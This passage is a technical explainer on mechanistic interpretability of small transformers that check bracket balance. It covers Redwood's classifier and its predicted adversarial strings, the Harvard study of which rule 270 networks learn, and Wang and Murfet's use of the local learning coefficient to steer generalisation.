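and the coefficient that head 0.0 should write is 1/m. The same surplus of one bracket therefore gives a weaker signal when the stretch is longer, which happens when the failure comes early in the string.

Head 0.0 also gives some attention to earlier brackets, which weakens the signal further. Say the failing position is q, and each earlier bracket gets r times the weight of a later one. The later brackets contribute a surplus of 1. The earlier ones must contain one extra closing bracket, so they contribute −r. Dividing by the total weight gives a coefficient of

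(1 − r) / (m + r(q − 1)).

The table applies this to strings of 40 brackets. The values of r are examples, not measurements.

| Failing position | Suffix length m | Open proportion | Coefficient, r = 0 | r = 1/20 | r = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37 | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 9 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.053 |
| 38 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.077 |

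A late failure always gives a stronger signal than an early one, but attention to earlier brackets removes much of the difference. Without that attention, a failure at position 38 gives a coefficient about 12 times as large as a failure at position 4. When r is one fifth, the ratio is less than 4.

The number of failing positions matters too. If a string has only one, head 2.1 can detect the problem only there, and a weak signal could reduce both the head's attention to that position and what it copies from it. Suppose that a clear failure gives a position a score advantage of 6, and that a signal half as strong gives an advantage of 3 and halves what the head copies. With one failing position out of 40, the attention on it falls from 91 percent to 34 percent. The head then writes only 17 percent of the largest possible failure signal (0.34 × 0.5), down from 91 percent. If a branch adds 1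 to the "balanced" score for a clean pass and subtracts 3 for a full failure, as in the earlier illustration, the total rises from −1.6 to 1.3, and the network would call the string balanced.

None of this guarantees a mistake. The vector at each position includes a position vector, so the MLPs could learn to respond to smaller coefficients at early positions, where real failures produce only small ones.

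### A candidate of 40 brackets

One string that should be difficult has 15 opening brackets, 15 closing ones, then `)(`, then 4 opening and 4 closing. With spaces added between the blocks, it looks like this:

`((((((((((((((( ))))))))))))))) )( (((( ))))`

The string has 20 brackets of each kind, starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. The elevation rises to 15, returns to 0 after position 30, and drops to −1 after position 31. The next bracket brings it back to 0, and it never goes negative again.

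| Position | Elevation before it | Brackets from there to the end | Open proportion | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 5 opening, 20 closing | 0.2 | pass |
| 31 | 0 | 5 opening, 5 closing | 1/2 | pass |
| 32 | −1 | 5 opening, 4 closing | **5/9** | **fail** |
| 33 | 0 | 4 opening, 4 closing | 1/2 | pass |

Position 32 is the only one that fails. Its coefficient is 1/9 if head 0.0 averages perfectly, and about 0.09 if the head gives each earlier bracket a twentieth of the weight it gives each later one. To reject the string, the MLPs must flag that position, and head 2.1 must pick it out from the other 39. The path through head 1.1, if it exists, would be a second way to reject the string.

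It is only a prediction that the network misclassifies this string. arena-in-12-weeks includes an optional exercise on adversarial examples for the bracket classifier, but gives no strings or probabilities. Checking should be quick, because the course's interactive explainer runs the ARENA checkpoint on a bracket sequence the reader chooses and displays the logits and classification.

### What accuracy on random strings rules out

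At any length above zero, there are exactly as many strings with equal bracket counts and one failing position as there are balanced strings. Each such unbalanced string consists of a balanced string A, then `)(`, then a balanced string B, where A or B may be empty. Rearranging the pieces as `(A)B` gives a balanced string. The step is reversible because the first bracket of any non-empty balanced string has exactly one partner, which determines A and B.

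At 40 brackets, that is about 0.6 percent of coin-flip strings. If Redwood's unbalanced random strings were like 40-bracket coin-flip strings, about 0.44 percent of its random data had a single failure. The network misclassifies only about 0.01 percent of that data, so it must reject nearly all the single-failure strings.

About 27 percent of these strings start with a closing bracket, which the first-bracket test catches. Another 27 percent end with an opening bracket, and this information reaches head 2.1 through the end token. The remaining 46 percent, about 0.2 percent of the random data, have neither giveaway. Even if all the network's mistakes were in this last group, it would still reject more than nine in ten of them, so a single failing position is not enough to fool it.

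A small coefficient also doesn't seem to be enough to fool the network. Among these strings, those that fail only at position 4 give the weakest signal, 0.027. On the same assumption, they make up about 0.03 percent of the random data, roughly three times the network's total error rate, so the network must reject at least half of them. A fixed cut-off between 0.027 and 0.111 would miss them all, which rules out the simplest version of the weak-signal prediction. If the candidate string does fool the network, the reason must be something other than its coefficient of 1/9, which is four times as large as 0.027.

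The equal-count branch also works with small coefficients. About 1 percent of 40-bracket coin-flip strings start with an opening bracket, pass the horizon test at every position, and have 19 opening and 21 closing brackets. Only the equal-count test rejects them, with a coefficient of −0.05. They would make up about 0.8 percent of the random data, so the network must get at least about 98 percent of them right.

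The candidate itself is much harder to judge from overall accuracy, because strings whose only failure is at position 32 make up about 0.009 percent of the random data. The network could misclassify all of them and still be right 99.99 percent of the time. By the same estimate, its training data contained only about eight random strings of this kind, and the candidate is one of about 136 million such strings.

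These figures depend on the assumption that the strings were all 40 brackets long. Shorter random strings contain a larger share of single failures, so including them would strengthen the conclusion about single failures as a whole. But if few of Redwood's strings were 40 brackets long, the network could do worse at that length than estimated.

### Why nested blocks may be harder

The candidate's brackets also come in long blocks of one kind, which may matter more than its coefficient. The blocks make head 0.0's average sensitive to uneven attention.

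From position 32 onwards, the string is five opening brackets followed by four closing ones. Suppose head 0.0 gives the opening brackets a ninth less weight than it should and the closing ones a ninth more. The opening brackets then contribute 5 × 8/9 = 40/9 and the closing ones 4 × 10/9 = 40/9, so they cancel and the failure signal disappears.

The string `(()()()()` has the same nine brackets in a different order, and position 32 still fails with a share of 5/9. But with the same uneven weights, its coefficient is 0.1, close to the ideal 0.111, because neighbouring opening and closing brackets get similar weights and their errors mostly cancel.

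The earlier part of the string could have the same effect. Suppose that the 15 opening brackets each get 17 percent of the average weight of a later bracket, and the 16 closing brackets, which are nearer to position 32, each get 23 percent. Together they contribute 15 × 0.17 − 16 × 0.23, or about −1.1, which is enough to cancel the later brackets' surplus of 1, although the weights differ by only 6 percentage points. The Redwood team describes the attention to earlier brackets as mostly flat, but whether it is flat enough to prevent this depends on the actual weights.

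Uneven attention can also help the network. If the first five brackets of the suffix got a ninth more weight and the last four a ninth less, the coefficient would double to about 0.22. But the same kind of unevenness would give some balanced strings a nonzero coefficient. In a string of 15 opening brackets, 15 closing, 5 opening and 5 closing, the share from position 31 is exactly 1/2, so the coefficient should be zero. If the last five opening brackets got a ninth more weight and the last five closing brackets a ninth less, the coefficient would be 0.111, as large as the one in the candidate's real failure. The account therefore predicts that the network will accept some unbalanced strings and reject some balanced ones.

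The adjusted open proportion can't predict which nested strings cause these errors. It is calculated as if the head's attention were spread evenly over the earlier brackets and evenly over the later ones, so its value depends only on how many of each kind there are. The nested suffix and its rearranged version therefore get the same value. Distinguishing them requires the head's attention weight at each position.

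The Redwood team similarly suggested that estimating the head's attention position by position would better match the network's imperfect heuristics and could help predict adversarial examples, but it didn't test this. The calculation is feasible because the attention weights at an opening bracket depend only on its position and the length of the string. A researcher could read the weights from the checkpoint, compute the coefficient at every opening bracket, and look for unbalanced strings whose largest coefficient is close to zero or negative.

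### Predicting a failure and finding one

A computer search could find misclassified strings without any understanding of the network. It could start from a correctly classified string, swap pairs of brackets, which preserves the counts of each type, and keep the swaps that move the logits towards the wrong label. Finding such strings would show that the network makes mistakes, but not that the account explains them.

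Explaining the mistakes afterwards would be weak evidence too. The account contains several imperfections, including uneven attention, false alarms at single positions and overlap between the branches, so a researcher could probably find one to fit almost any mistake. In a fair test, the researcher would predict which strings the network will misclassify before running it, then compare the error rate on those strings with the rate on others of the same length and failing position. The nested and rearranged suffixes would suit this test because they differ only in the order of the brackets.

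A string that fools one head may not fool the whole network. For example, `)))))(` may fool head 2.1, but the equal-count branch should still reject it.

### A bracket counter in a language model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on another network that averages over brackets. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. One task was to close a list with `]` if it was flat or `]]` if it was nested. In the model they examined, an attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the context and averages a signal that is active at each opening bracket. A later head uses this average to set how strongly it attends to the context instead of to a default position. This acts as a threshold, so the head favours `]]` only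 when the average is high enough.

Gao and colleagues used this circuit to predict two ways to fool the model, and both worked. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment raised the average and made the model close a flat list with `]]`. A very long nested list lowered the average, and the model closed it with a single `]`. The second attack worked on the full model as well as on the extracted circuit, and the errors correlated with the strength of the averaged signal. This attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability, so the weakness doesn't come from the sparse training.

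Dilution is a more serious problem for that circuit than for the bracket classifier. If the only opening brackets in the context are the ones still open, the average is proportional to 1/n for a flat list of n tokens and 2/n for a nested one. A nested list of 200 tokens then has the same average as a flat list of 100, so no fixed threshold can classify both correctly. The horizon test instead compares a surplus with zero, and dividing a positive surplus by a greater length shrinks it but keeps it positive. Longer strings still leave the bracket classifier less room for error, but its limit of 40 brackets restricts how small the signal can get.

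### When reliable heads are outweighed

A network can also find the right answer and still output a wrong one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete short lines of code, such as `print(str(str(123`, with a single token containing the right number of closing brackets, from one to four. All seven handled one and two brackets perfectly, but every GPT-2 model scored 0 percent on four.

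Rai and colleagues checked whether the direct contribution of each attention head and neuron favoured the correct token over the other three. Most of the accurate components were accurate for only one number of brackets, which is weak evidence of skill because a component that always favours `)))` would score 100 percent whenever three brackets were needed. A few heads did better, including one in CodeLlama-7b that was almost always right for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96 percent. The researchers conclude that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones.

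They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0 to about 100 percent. Boosting up to 60 heads did the same for the other models, except for GPT-2 Small on four brackets, an exception they couldn't explain. They caution that their synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. The test prompts used the same templates as the prompts for choosing the heads, with different numbers filled in.

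The bracket classifier also adds up the outputs of several heads, so head 2.1 could detect a failure and still be outweighed. On the 40-bracket candidate, heads 1.0 and 2.0 would correctly detect equal counts, but their push towards "balanced" could be stronger than a weak "unbalanced" signal from head 2.1. If the network does misclassify the string, doubling head 2.1's output would help locate the problem. If the classification changed to "unbalanced", that would suggest that head 2.1 had detected the failure but its signal was too weak. If the classification stayed the same, the signal was probably lost earlier, in head 0.0's average or in the MLPs that read it.

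## Do other networks learn the same rule, and what decides it?

Everything so far concerns one set of trained weights. A network trained from different random starting weights might check balance in another way, or not check it at all, and still classify the same training strings correctly. The most direct test would be to retrain Redwood's design many times, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

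Ben-Adeola (2024), in *LLM và Leetcode (Phần 1 & 2)*, used a network close to the original design, with three layers, two heads per layer, 56 dimensions and two-way attention. The write-up is also known as "Circuit Tea Leaves" and is available in English on HackerNoon. It can't serve as a replication, because it reports no accuracy and defers its analysis of the network's internals to a promised third part. Another problem is that the published code builds a single layer and applies it three times, so the layers share their weights. The code also makes balanced strings only by placing simple nests such as `(())` side by side, which never produces `(()())`. With the code's ten-bracket limit, this gives 31 distinct balanced strings, few enough for a network to memorise.

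### Training strings that fit two rules

Much better evidence comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (July 2025), in which a Harvard University team trained 270 transformers on strings that don't reveal which of two rules is correct.

Half of the training strings are balanced. The other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The team generated these by choosing each bracket at random and discarding any string with equal counts. The Equal-Count rule and the Nested rule therefore give the same label to every training string and disagree only on the withheld strings.

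| Example | Equal-Count rule | Nested rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | training |
| `(()(((` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | test only |

The strings have up to 40 brackets and about 20 on average. According to *Patterning*, which reuses the data, their length is always even, so the numbers of opening and closing brackets in an unbalanced training string differ by at least two. The team trained each network on 200,000 distinct strings, using each string five times, and then tested the network on 1,000 new strings of the kinds used in training and 1,000 of the withheld kind.

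A network's score is the percentage of the 1,000 withheld strings that it classifies correctly under the Nested rule. That rule rejects all of them, so a network scores 100 percent if it does the same and 0 if it accepts them all. Nothing in the training data favours the Nested rule, so a network can score 0 even if its training succeeded.

Redwood's network has two-way attention and answers at the start token. The Harvard networks have causal attention, so the team reads the answer at the end token, the only one that can draw on the whole string. A causal network would more naturally measure shares from the left end.

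More importantly, Redwood's random training strings included unbalanced ones with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the Harvard training data had none. A network that only counted parentheses would have been penalized for misclassifying those strings.

The team varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of heads per layer (two or four), and the strength of weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. For each of the 18 combinations, the team trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data.

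### Where the networks end up

All 270 networks reach at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings within the first 900,000 of their million training examples. On the withheld strings, their accuracy ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

The Harvard team compared the networks by mapping each one's output probabilities on the withheld strings with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together. The map has three clusters. Networks in the first accept nearly every withheld string, those in the second reject most of them, and those in the third score about 55 percent because they judge by the first bracket.

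| Layers | Networks | Accept every withheld string | Reject at least 90% of them | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | Equal-Count |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | close to Nested, scoring about 90% |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | widely spread, with 20 networks scoring below 10% |

The team takes the clusters as evidence that a network follows one rule or another, with no continuum between them. This fits the Equal-Count end well, where 66 networks (24.4 percent) accept all 1,000 strings, but it fits the Nested end less well, where only 28 networks reject at least 90 percent of the strings and only three reject all of them.

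Many networks also never settled on either rule. The team counted a network as settled if its score stayed at or below 20 percent, or at or above 80 percent, for almost all of the rest of training. Only 53 percent of the networks met this standard. Networks that follow the first bracket can't meet it, but there are at most 18 of them, so about 40 percent of all the networks neither settled on a rule nor followed the first bracket.

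"Nested" is therefore a generous label for a typical network in that cluster, which still accepts about one in ten of the withheld strings. Redwood's network does far better on strings of this kind. About 74 percent of its random strings were unbalanced. If those resembled strings of 40 brackets chosen by coin flip, about 12 percent of them had equal counts, or about 9 percent of all the random strings. The network misclassifies only 0.01 percent of all the random strings, so even if every mistake fell within that 9 percent, it would be wrong on only about one in 900 of them. The comparison is loose because the two sets of networks differ in design as well as data. Still, it fits the expectation that a network learns to reject near misses more reliably when its training includes them.

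### Networks that fall back on the first bracket

The networks in the third cluster accept a withheld string if it starts with an opening bracket and reject it if it starts with a closing one. The Harvard team calls this the First-Symbol heuristic. It scores about 55 percent because that share of the withheld strings start with a closing bracket.

This happens only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, and in roughly half of those 30. (Counts in different passages and versions of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* run from 12 to 18.)

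On familiar strings, these networks must use more than the first bracket. Every balanced string starts with an opening bracket, but so do half of the unbalanced training strings. Checking only the first bracket would therefore give 75 percent accuracy, but these networks score above 99 percent.

The team hypothesizes that the heuristic is left over from early training. A network first learns to look at the opening symbol, because that is easy and helps a little. Later it learns to count, and it suppresses the older circuit on the kinds of string it trains on. It doesn't learn to suppress that circuit on withheld strings, so the older circuit still determines the answer for them.

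Two observations support this. First, no network trained with weight decay ends up using the heuristic, which is expected because weight decay should gradually remove a circuit that no longer lowers the loss. Second, most one-layer networks, including many that end up using the Equal-Count rule, appear to pass through a first-bracket phase during training.

The evidence for that phase is partly indirect. The team saved each network at five points in training and had only its score between those points. Saved one-layer networks that scored between 54 and 56 percent almost always classified sequences by their first bracket. But a score in that range isn't enough by itself to show that a network classifies this way, because two- and three-layer networks also pass through that range, and their saved copies don't use the heuristic.

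A simpler explanation, which the team doesn't discuss, is that a network accepts a string only if it has equal counts of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry this combined check in Redwood's network. The check gets every familiar string right. All the withheld strings have equal counts, so on them the check depends only on the first bracket and gives the same answers as the First-Symbol heuristic.

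Under this explanation, the network applies one rule everywhere and has no old circuit to suppress. The explanation also fits the other evidence. The counting half of the check is enough to classify familiar strings, so weight decay would tend to remove the first-bracket half. The plot of the first-bracket phases includes only moments when a network already scored at least 99 percent on familiar strings, and so had already learned to count.

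Measuring how strongly the first bracket affects the logits could help distinguish the two explanations. The effect should be much weaker on familiar strings than on withheld ones if the network suppresses an old circuit, but it could be similar on both if the network uses a combined check.

### Depth, weight decay and luck

No one-layer network learned the Nested rule, and the mechanism in Redwood's network suggests a reason. That network uses one round of attention to measure the share at each position and another to collect the failures at the token that gives the answer. A one-layer network has only one round, so its end token can average over the brackets but can't read the averages computed at other positions.

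A second layer removes this obstacle, and most two-layer networks learn something close to the Nested rule. Only about 2 percent of them score below 20 percent on the withheld strings. Three-layer networks learn to count much more often than two-layer ones, even though they could leave the extra layer nearly idle. Earlier work on other tasks found the same rise and fall with depth, but the Harvard results don't explain it.

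Weight decay pushes networks of different depths in different directions:

- All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay follow the Equal-Count rule.
- Weight decay moves two-layer networks towards the Nested rule. At the stronger setting, all 30 score above 50 percent.
- It moves three-layer networks towards the Equal-Count rule.

The Harvard team concludes that which rule is simplest depends on the network's architecture. So even if weight decay favours simple solutions, as researchers often say, it may not favour counting at every depth, although counting looks simpler than checking nesting.

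The number of heads had no detectable effect at any depth. The four-head networks have the same number of weights as the two-head ones, divided among more heads, so this comparison doesn't test whether larger networks behave differently.

Chance has a large effect on a network's score. The team compared networks with identical settings that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their training strings. Either difference often changed the score by 10 percentage points or more, and in extreme cases by more than 90. The two had about equal influence.

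The revised version of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* fits a simple statistical model that predicts whether a network belongs to the Nested cluster from its settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). On networks left out of the fit, the model ranked a random Nested network above a random network from outside the cluster 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

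When the team instead left out all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay, the figure fell to 54 percent. It was almost bound to fall, because those 30 networks differ only in their number of heads, which has no detectable effect, and in their random seeds. So the settings help a lot in predicting which rule a network is likely to learn, but they can't distinguish between two networks trained with the same depth and weight decay.

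The kind of network also matters. The team trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory after each. Every LSTM that learned the familiar strings scored above 60 percent on the withheld ones, so none of them follows the Equal-Count rule. An LSTM can keep a running elevation in its memory, which may make a dip below zero easy to detect. But looking at the first bracket alone gives 55 percent, so the result is better evidence that LSTMs don't merely count than that they check nesting fully.

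Some transformers settle on the Equal-Count rule at about the time they master the familiar strings, while those that settle on the Nested rule often take much longer. Researchers call this kind of delayed change structural grokking. Because of it, the length of training can also affect which rule a network learns, even after accuracy on familiar strings has stopped improving.

### Measuring how tightly training constrains a solution

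If the simplest rule depends on the network, predicting it requires a measure of simplicity that also depends on the network. George Wang and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, a research organisation, use such a measure in *Patterning*, released in January 2026 and presented at the ICML machine-learning conference later that year. They ask which training data would lead a network to generalise in a chosen way, and they test their answer on the Harvard team's bracket task.

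Their measure is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Take a trained network and consider all the nearby settings of its weights that raise the loss by less than some small amount ε. Now halve ε. Fewer settings qualify, and the LLC measures how quickly they disappear:

LLC = −log₂ (volume of settings within ε/2 ÷ volume of settings within ε), in the limit of very small ε.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0. The loss is below ε when w is within √ε of zero. Halving ε shrinks this range to 71 percent of its former width, which gives an LLC of 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, it is flatter near zero, so the range shrinks only to 84 percent and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

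A higher LLC means that fewer changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, so the weights have to be set more precisely.

The theory connects this to the choice between rules. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data. If solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, the odds in favour of A are roughly

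n^(LLC of B − LLC of A).

The Equal-Count and Nested rules both fit the training strings perfectly, so the theory predicts that learning will favour whichever has the lower LLC. With 200,000 examples, an LLC lower by 1 would favour a solution by a factor of about 200,000, ignoring smaller terms in the formula.

In practice, networks learn by following the slope of the loss downhill from a random start, not by Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet say that the match between the two is still a hypothesis. The Harvard results show that networks with identical settings can learn different rules, so a lower LLC could at most make a rule more likely.

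### Finding strings that favour one rule

The LLC depends on the training data as well as the network, because different strings constrain the weights in different ways. Wang and Murfet define a string's susceptibility as how much a solution's LLC rises when that string counts slightly more in training. To estimate it, they move a trained network's weights at random near their final values and measure how the loss on that string varies with the loss on the whole training set.

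If a string has a high susceptibility for one rule and a low one for the other, adding more strings like it should make the first rule harder to maintain and push training towards the second. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best weight for each string is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities. The general formula is more complicated.

*Patterning* estimated susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of the Harvard networks. Two kinds of string stood out when it compared the three networks that scored highest on the withheld strings, at about 91 percent, with the three that scored lowest, at 11 percent or less.

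"Almost nested" strings are balanced strings followed by two extra closing brackets. They had high susceptibility in the high-scoring networks, so adding them should discourage the Nested rule.

"Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their elevation spends at least as many steps below zero as above it. They had relatively high susceptibility in the low-scoring networks, so adding them should discourage the Equal-Count rule. The choice involved some judgement, because the strings with the highest susceptibility were balanced. The researchers couldn't see a clear pattern in those, so they used unbalanced strings whose susceptibility was nearly as high.

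Both kinds have unequal counts, so both rules reject them. Adding them gives the network no example on which the rules disagree.

The researchers generated many more strings of each kind and used them to replace part of the ordinary unbalanced data. They trained 100 new networks on each of the two modified datasets and another 100 on the original.

| | Original | Almost nested | Almost equal |
|---|---|---|---|
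| Example of an added string | none | `(()())))` | `)))(((((` |
| Distinct strings added | 0 | 18,300 | 19,000 |
| Copies of each | none | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary unbalanced strings removed | 0 | 36,600 | 67,100 |
| Mean score on withheld strings | 0.310 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks adopted the Equal-Count rule, and their mean score fell from 0.310 to 0.004. The almost-equal strings instead raised the mean to 0.497.

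These means combine networks that follow different rules, so 0.497 doesn't imply that a typical network rejects half of the withheld strings. If every network scored either 0 or 0.9, the change from 0.310 to 0.497 would mean that the share of Nested networks rose from about 34% to about 55%. Some networks score in between, so these percentages are rough.

The almost-equal strings had the weaker effect even though they made up about 70 percent of the unbalanced strings in their dataset, compared with 37 percent for the almost-nested ones. Wang and Murfet suggest that this is because almost-equal strings were already more common. In 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 3,700 were almost-equal and only about 500 were almost-nested, so adding almost-nested strings changed the training data more.

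In the published figures for the almost-equal dataset, four copies of 19,000 strings make 76,000, which is 8,900 more than the number removed. Either the dataset grew and was no longer half balanced, or one of the figures is wrong.

### The right result by an unexpected route

Wang and Murfet also checked whether the new strings changed the LLCs as they had intended. They took 15 of the Harvard team's three-layer networks and estimated each one's LLC on all three datasets.

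As planned, the almost-nested strings raised the LLC substantially in networks close to the Nested rule and hardly changed it in Equal-Count networks.

The almost-equal strings were meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks, but the LLC fell in all the networks, and it fell much further in those close to the Nested rule. The gap between the rules still moved in favour of the Nested rule, so the retrained networks shifted in the intended direction. The added strings did this by making the Nested rule easier to maintain, rather than by making the Equal-Count rule harder to maintain as planned.

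The researchers suggest that replacing two-thirds of the unbalanced strings was too large a change for their method, which assumes very small adjustments to the data.

A more concrete reason may be how often the elevation falls below zero in each kind of string. In an almost-nested string, it does so at only the last two positions. A network that detects such positions has little evidence there, so small changes to its weights could make it miss them. In the almost-equal example `)))(((((`, the elevation is below zero at five of the eight positions, so the network could miss several and still reject the string. A network that only counts parentheses has no such advantage on almost-equal strings, because both kinds of string have a surplus of two. If this is right, almost-nested strings should be hard for the Nested rule and almost-equal strings easy for it, which matches the changes in the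 LLC. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of training strings can determine which rule a network learns, even when every string fits both rules. The evidence that the LLC explains why is weaker. One of the two predictions about the LLC failed, and the modified datasets also contain fewer distinct unbalanced strings than the original and repeat some of them. Training more networks on a dataset with the same number of removed and repeated strings, but with the repeated ones chosen at random, would show how much of the effect comes from the particular strings.

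The method also needs networks of both kinds to start with. Wang and Murfet found their strings by comparing networks whose scores on the withheld strings they already knew. Anyone who has the withheld strings and wants the Nested rule could instead add them to the training data, labelled as unbalanced, so that a network that only counted would get them wrong.

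## Do the attention patterns that reveal the rule also carry it out?

Without strings like the withheld ones, someone couldn't tell from a Harvard network's answers which rule it follows, and would have to look for signs inside the network. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* finds that the attention patterns of its 270 networks, measured only on familiar strings, predict fairly well which rule a network will follow on the withheld ones. But when the Harvard researchers flattened the patterns, some networks moved closer to the Nested rule, so a pattern can indicate a rule without helping to carry it out.

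### Two kinds of head

These networks produce their classification at the end token, so the team examined how each head spreads that token's attention over the brackets. The team calls a position a violation if the elevation there is negative, because a balanced string has no such position. A head favours violations on a given string if, for some threshold t, every violation gets an attention weight of at least t and every other position gets less than t. It favours non-violations if this separation is reversed.

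The team calls a head hierarchical if it does one or the other on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both kinds of position. This standard is strict, because if 5 of a string's 20 positions are violations, randomly ordered weights would have only a 1 in 15,504 chance of ranking those five highest. But it depends only on the order of the weights, so a head can meet it while giving violations barely more attention than other positions.

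Nearly all hierarchical heads are of two types:

- A violation-detecting head favours violations whatever the rest of the string looks like.
- A sign-matching head favours violations if the string ends with a negative elevation, and non-violations if it ends at zero or above.

The first version of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* uses the last string in the table as a worked example. Changing the string's ending gives two strings of the familiar kind.

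| String | Kind | Elevations | Violation-detecting head favours positions | Sign-matching head favours positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())())` | familiar | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
| `())(((` | familiar | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| `())()(` | withheld | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0 | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |

Among networks with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81 percent have only sign-matching heads, 9 percent have only violation-detecting heads, 8 percent have both and 2 percent have neither. Sign-matching heads, the most common type, should direct attention away from the violations on every withheld string, because all those strings end at zero.

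None of the networks has a hierarchical head in its first layer. This is expected, because a first-layer head can use only the type and position of each bracket. It therefore gives the same score to the closing bracket at position 3 in `())()(`, where the elevation is −1, and in `(()())`, where it is 1. A head can follow elevation only after an earlier layer has computed something like it.

### Heads that change type on withheld strings

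A head's type on familiar strings doesn't always stay the same on the withheld strings. About 23 percent of the hierarchical heads stop meeting the 80 percent standard, and 25 percent of the sign-matching heads become violation detectors. The team saw no violation-detecting head switch to favouring non-violations. It concludes that a description of one head's behaviour is hard to extend to new kinds of data.

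The switch may be less of a change than it seems. Familiar strings that contain a violation have unequal counts and an even length, so they end at an elevation of 2 or more, or −2 or less. They don't show what a sign-matching head does when the final elevation is zero. Suppose that a head gives position j the score

(E + a) · e_j,

where E is the final elevation, e_j is the elevation at position j and a is a constant. Attention scores are products of a query and a key, so a head could compute something like this if the end token carried E and each bracket carried its own elevation. For any a between −2 and 2, the head is sign-matching on familiar strings. On withheld strings E is zero and the score is a · e_j, so the head favours non-violations if a is positive and violations if a is negative. A quarter of the heads could therefore switch type while applying the same formula throughout. This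 is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have looked for such a formula in the weights.

### How well the heads predict the rule

One-layer networks have no hierarchical heads and never learn the Nested rule, so the useful comparison is among the 180 networks with two or three layers. The simplest way to predict whether one of these will reject more than half of the withheld strings is to check whether it has at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings. Of the networks with such a head, 96 percent reject more than half of the withheld strings, but only 68 percent of the networks that reject more than half have such a head.

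Most two-layer networks reject more than half of the withheld strings anyway, so the 96 percent should be read against that baseline. A fairer test compares networks trained with the same depth and weight decay. In every two- or three-layer group with mixed results, the median score of the networks without a hierarchical head is no higher than the bottom quartile of those with one.

The Harvard team also tested the heads with the ranking test it had used for the training settings, this time adding a third predictor. Guessing scores 50 percent on this test.

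| Predictor | Randomly chosen new networks | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 85% | 73% |
| Five general attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings alone | 95% | 54% |

The heads add most when the combination is new, since the settings are then barely better than guessing.

The middle row casts doubt on the idea that the heads predict well because their patterns resemble the rule. The five statistics, which include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, don't measure elevation, yet they predict at least as well as the heads. But the statistics had an advantage, because the team fitted them to networks whose behaviour it already knew. A researcher could make the prediction from hierarchical heads before seeing any network's answers on withheld strings, because it starts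 from an idea of what a network that checks nesting might look like inside.

### What happens when the team flattens the patterns

To test whether the networks use these patterns, the team replaced every head's attention weights with equal weights over all the positions it can attend to, a method called uniform attention ablation. They left the rest of the network unchanged, including what each head copies from those positions. They ablated all the heads at once because some networks have several heads of the same type, and because ablating only hierarchical heads would change some networks more than others.

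For this test, the team sorted heads by their behaviour on the withheld strings. In networks with violation-detecting heads, flattening attention lowered accuracy on those strings, as expected if these heads help the network find violations. In networks with sign-matching heads, it raised accuracy, so the sign-matching patterns had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule that those patterns predict.

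The direction of both effects makes sense if the networks reject a string by reading a failure signal at its violations. In `())()(`, two of the six brackets are violations, so even attention over the brackets gives them a third of the weight. Flattening attention therefore weakens the failure signal in a violation-detecting head, which gives violations more than a third of the weight, and strengthens it in a sign-matching head, which gives them less.

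This would also explain why a sign-matching head predicts the Nested rule. The head can separate violations from other positions only if an earlier layer has computed the sign of the elevation, or something close to it, which a network also needs to check nesting. The head's pattern then shows that the network has this information, even though the head directs attention to the wrong places. The Harvard team doesn't test this explanation, but suggests that the heads are either side effects of learning the Nested rule or mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The team rules out leftovers from early training because sign-matching heads are more common in networks trained with weight decay, which should have removed them.

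Flattening every head at once removes the hierarchical patterns, but it also changes what the first layer computes. With causal attention, even weights there give each position an exact average of the brackets so far, and the sign of that average is the sign of the elevation. A network whose first layer had learned a slightly uneven average might improve for that reason alone. This is less likely to be the full explanation because flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, as did replacing each head's pattern with its average over the withheld strings.

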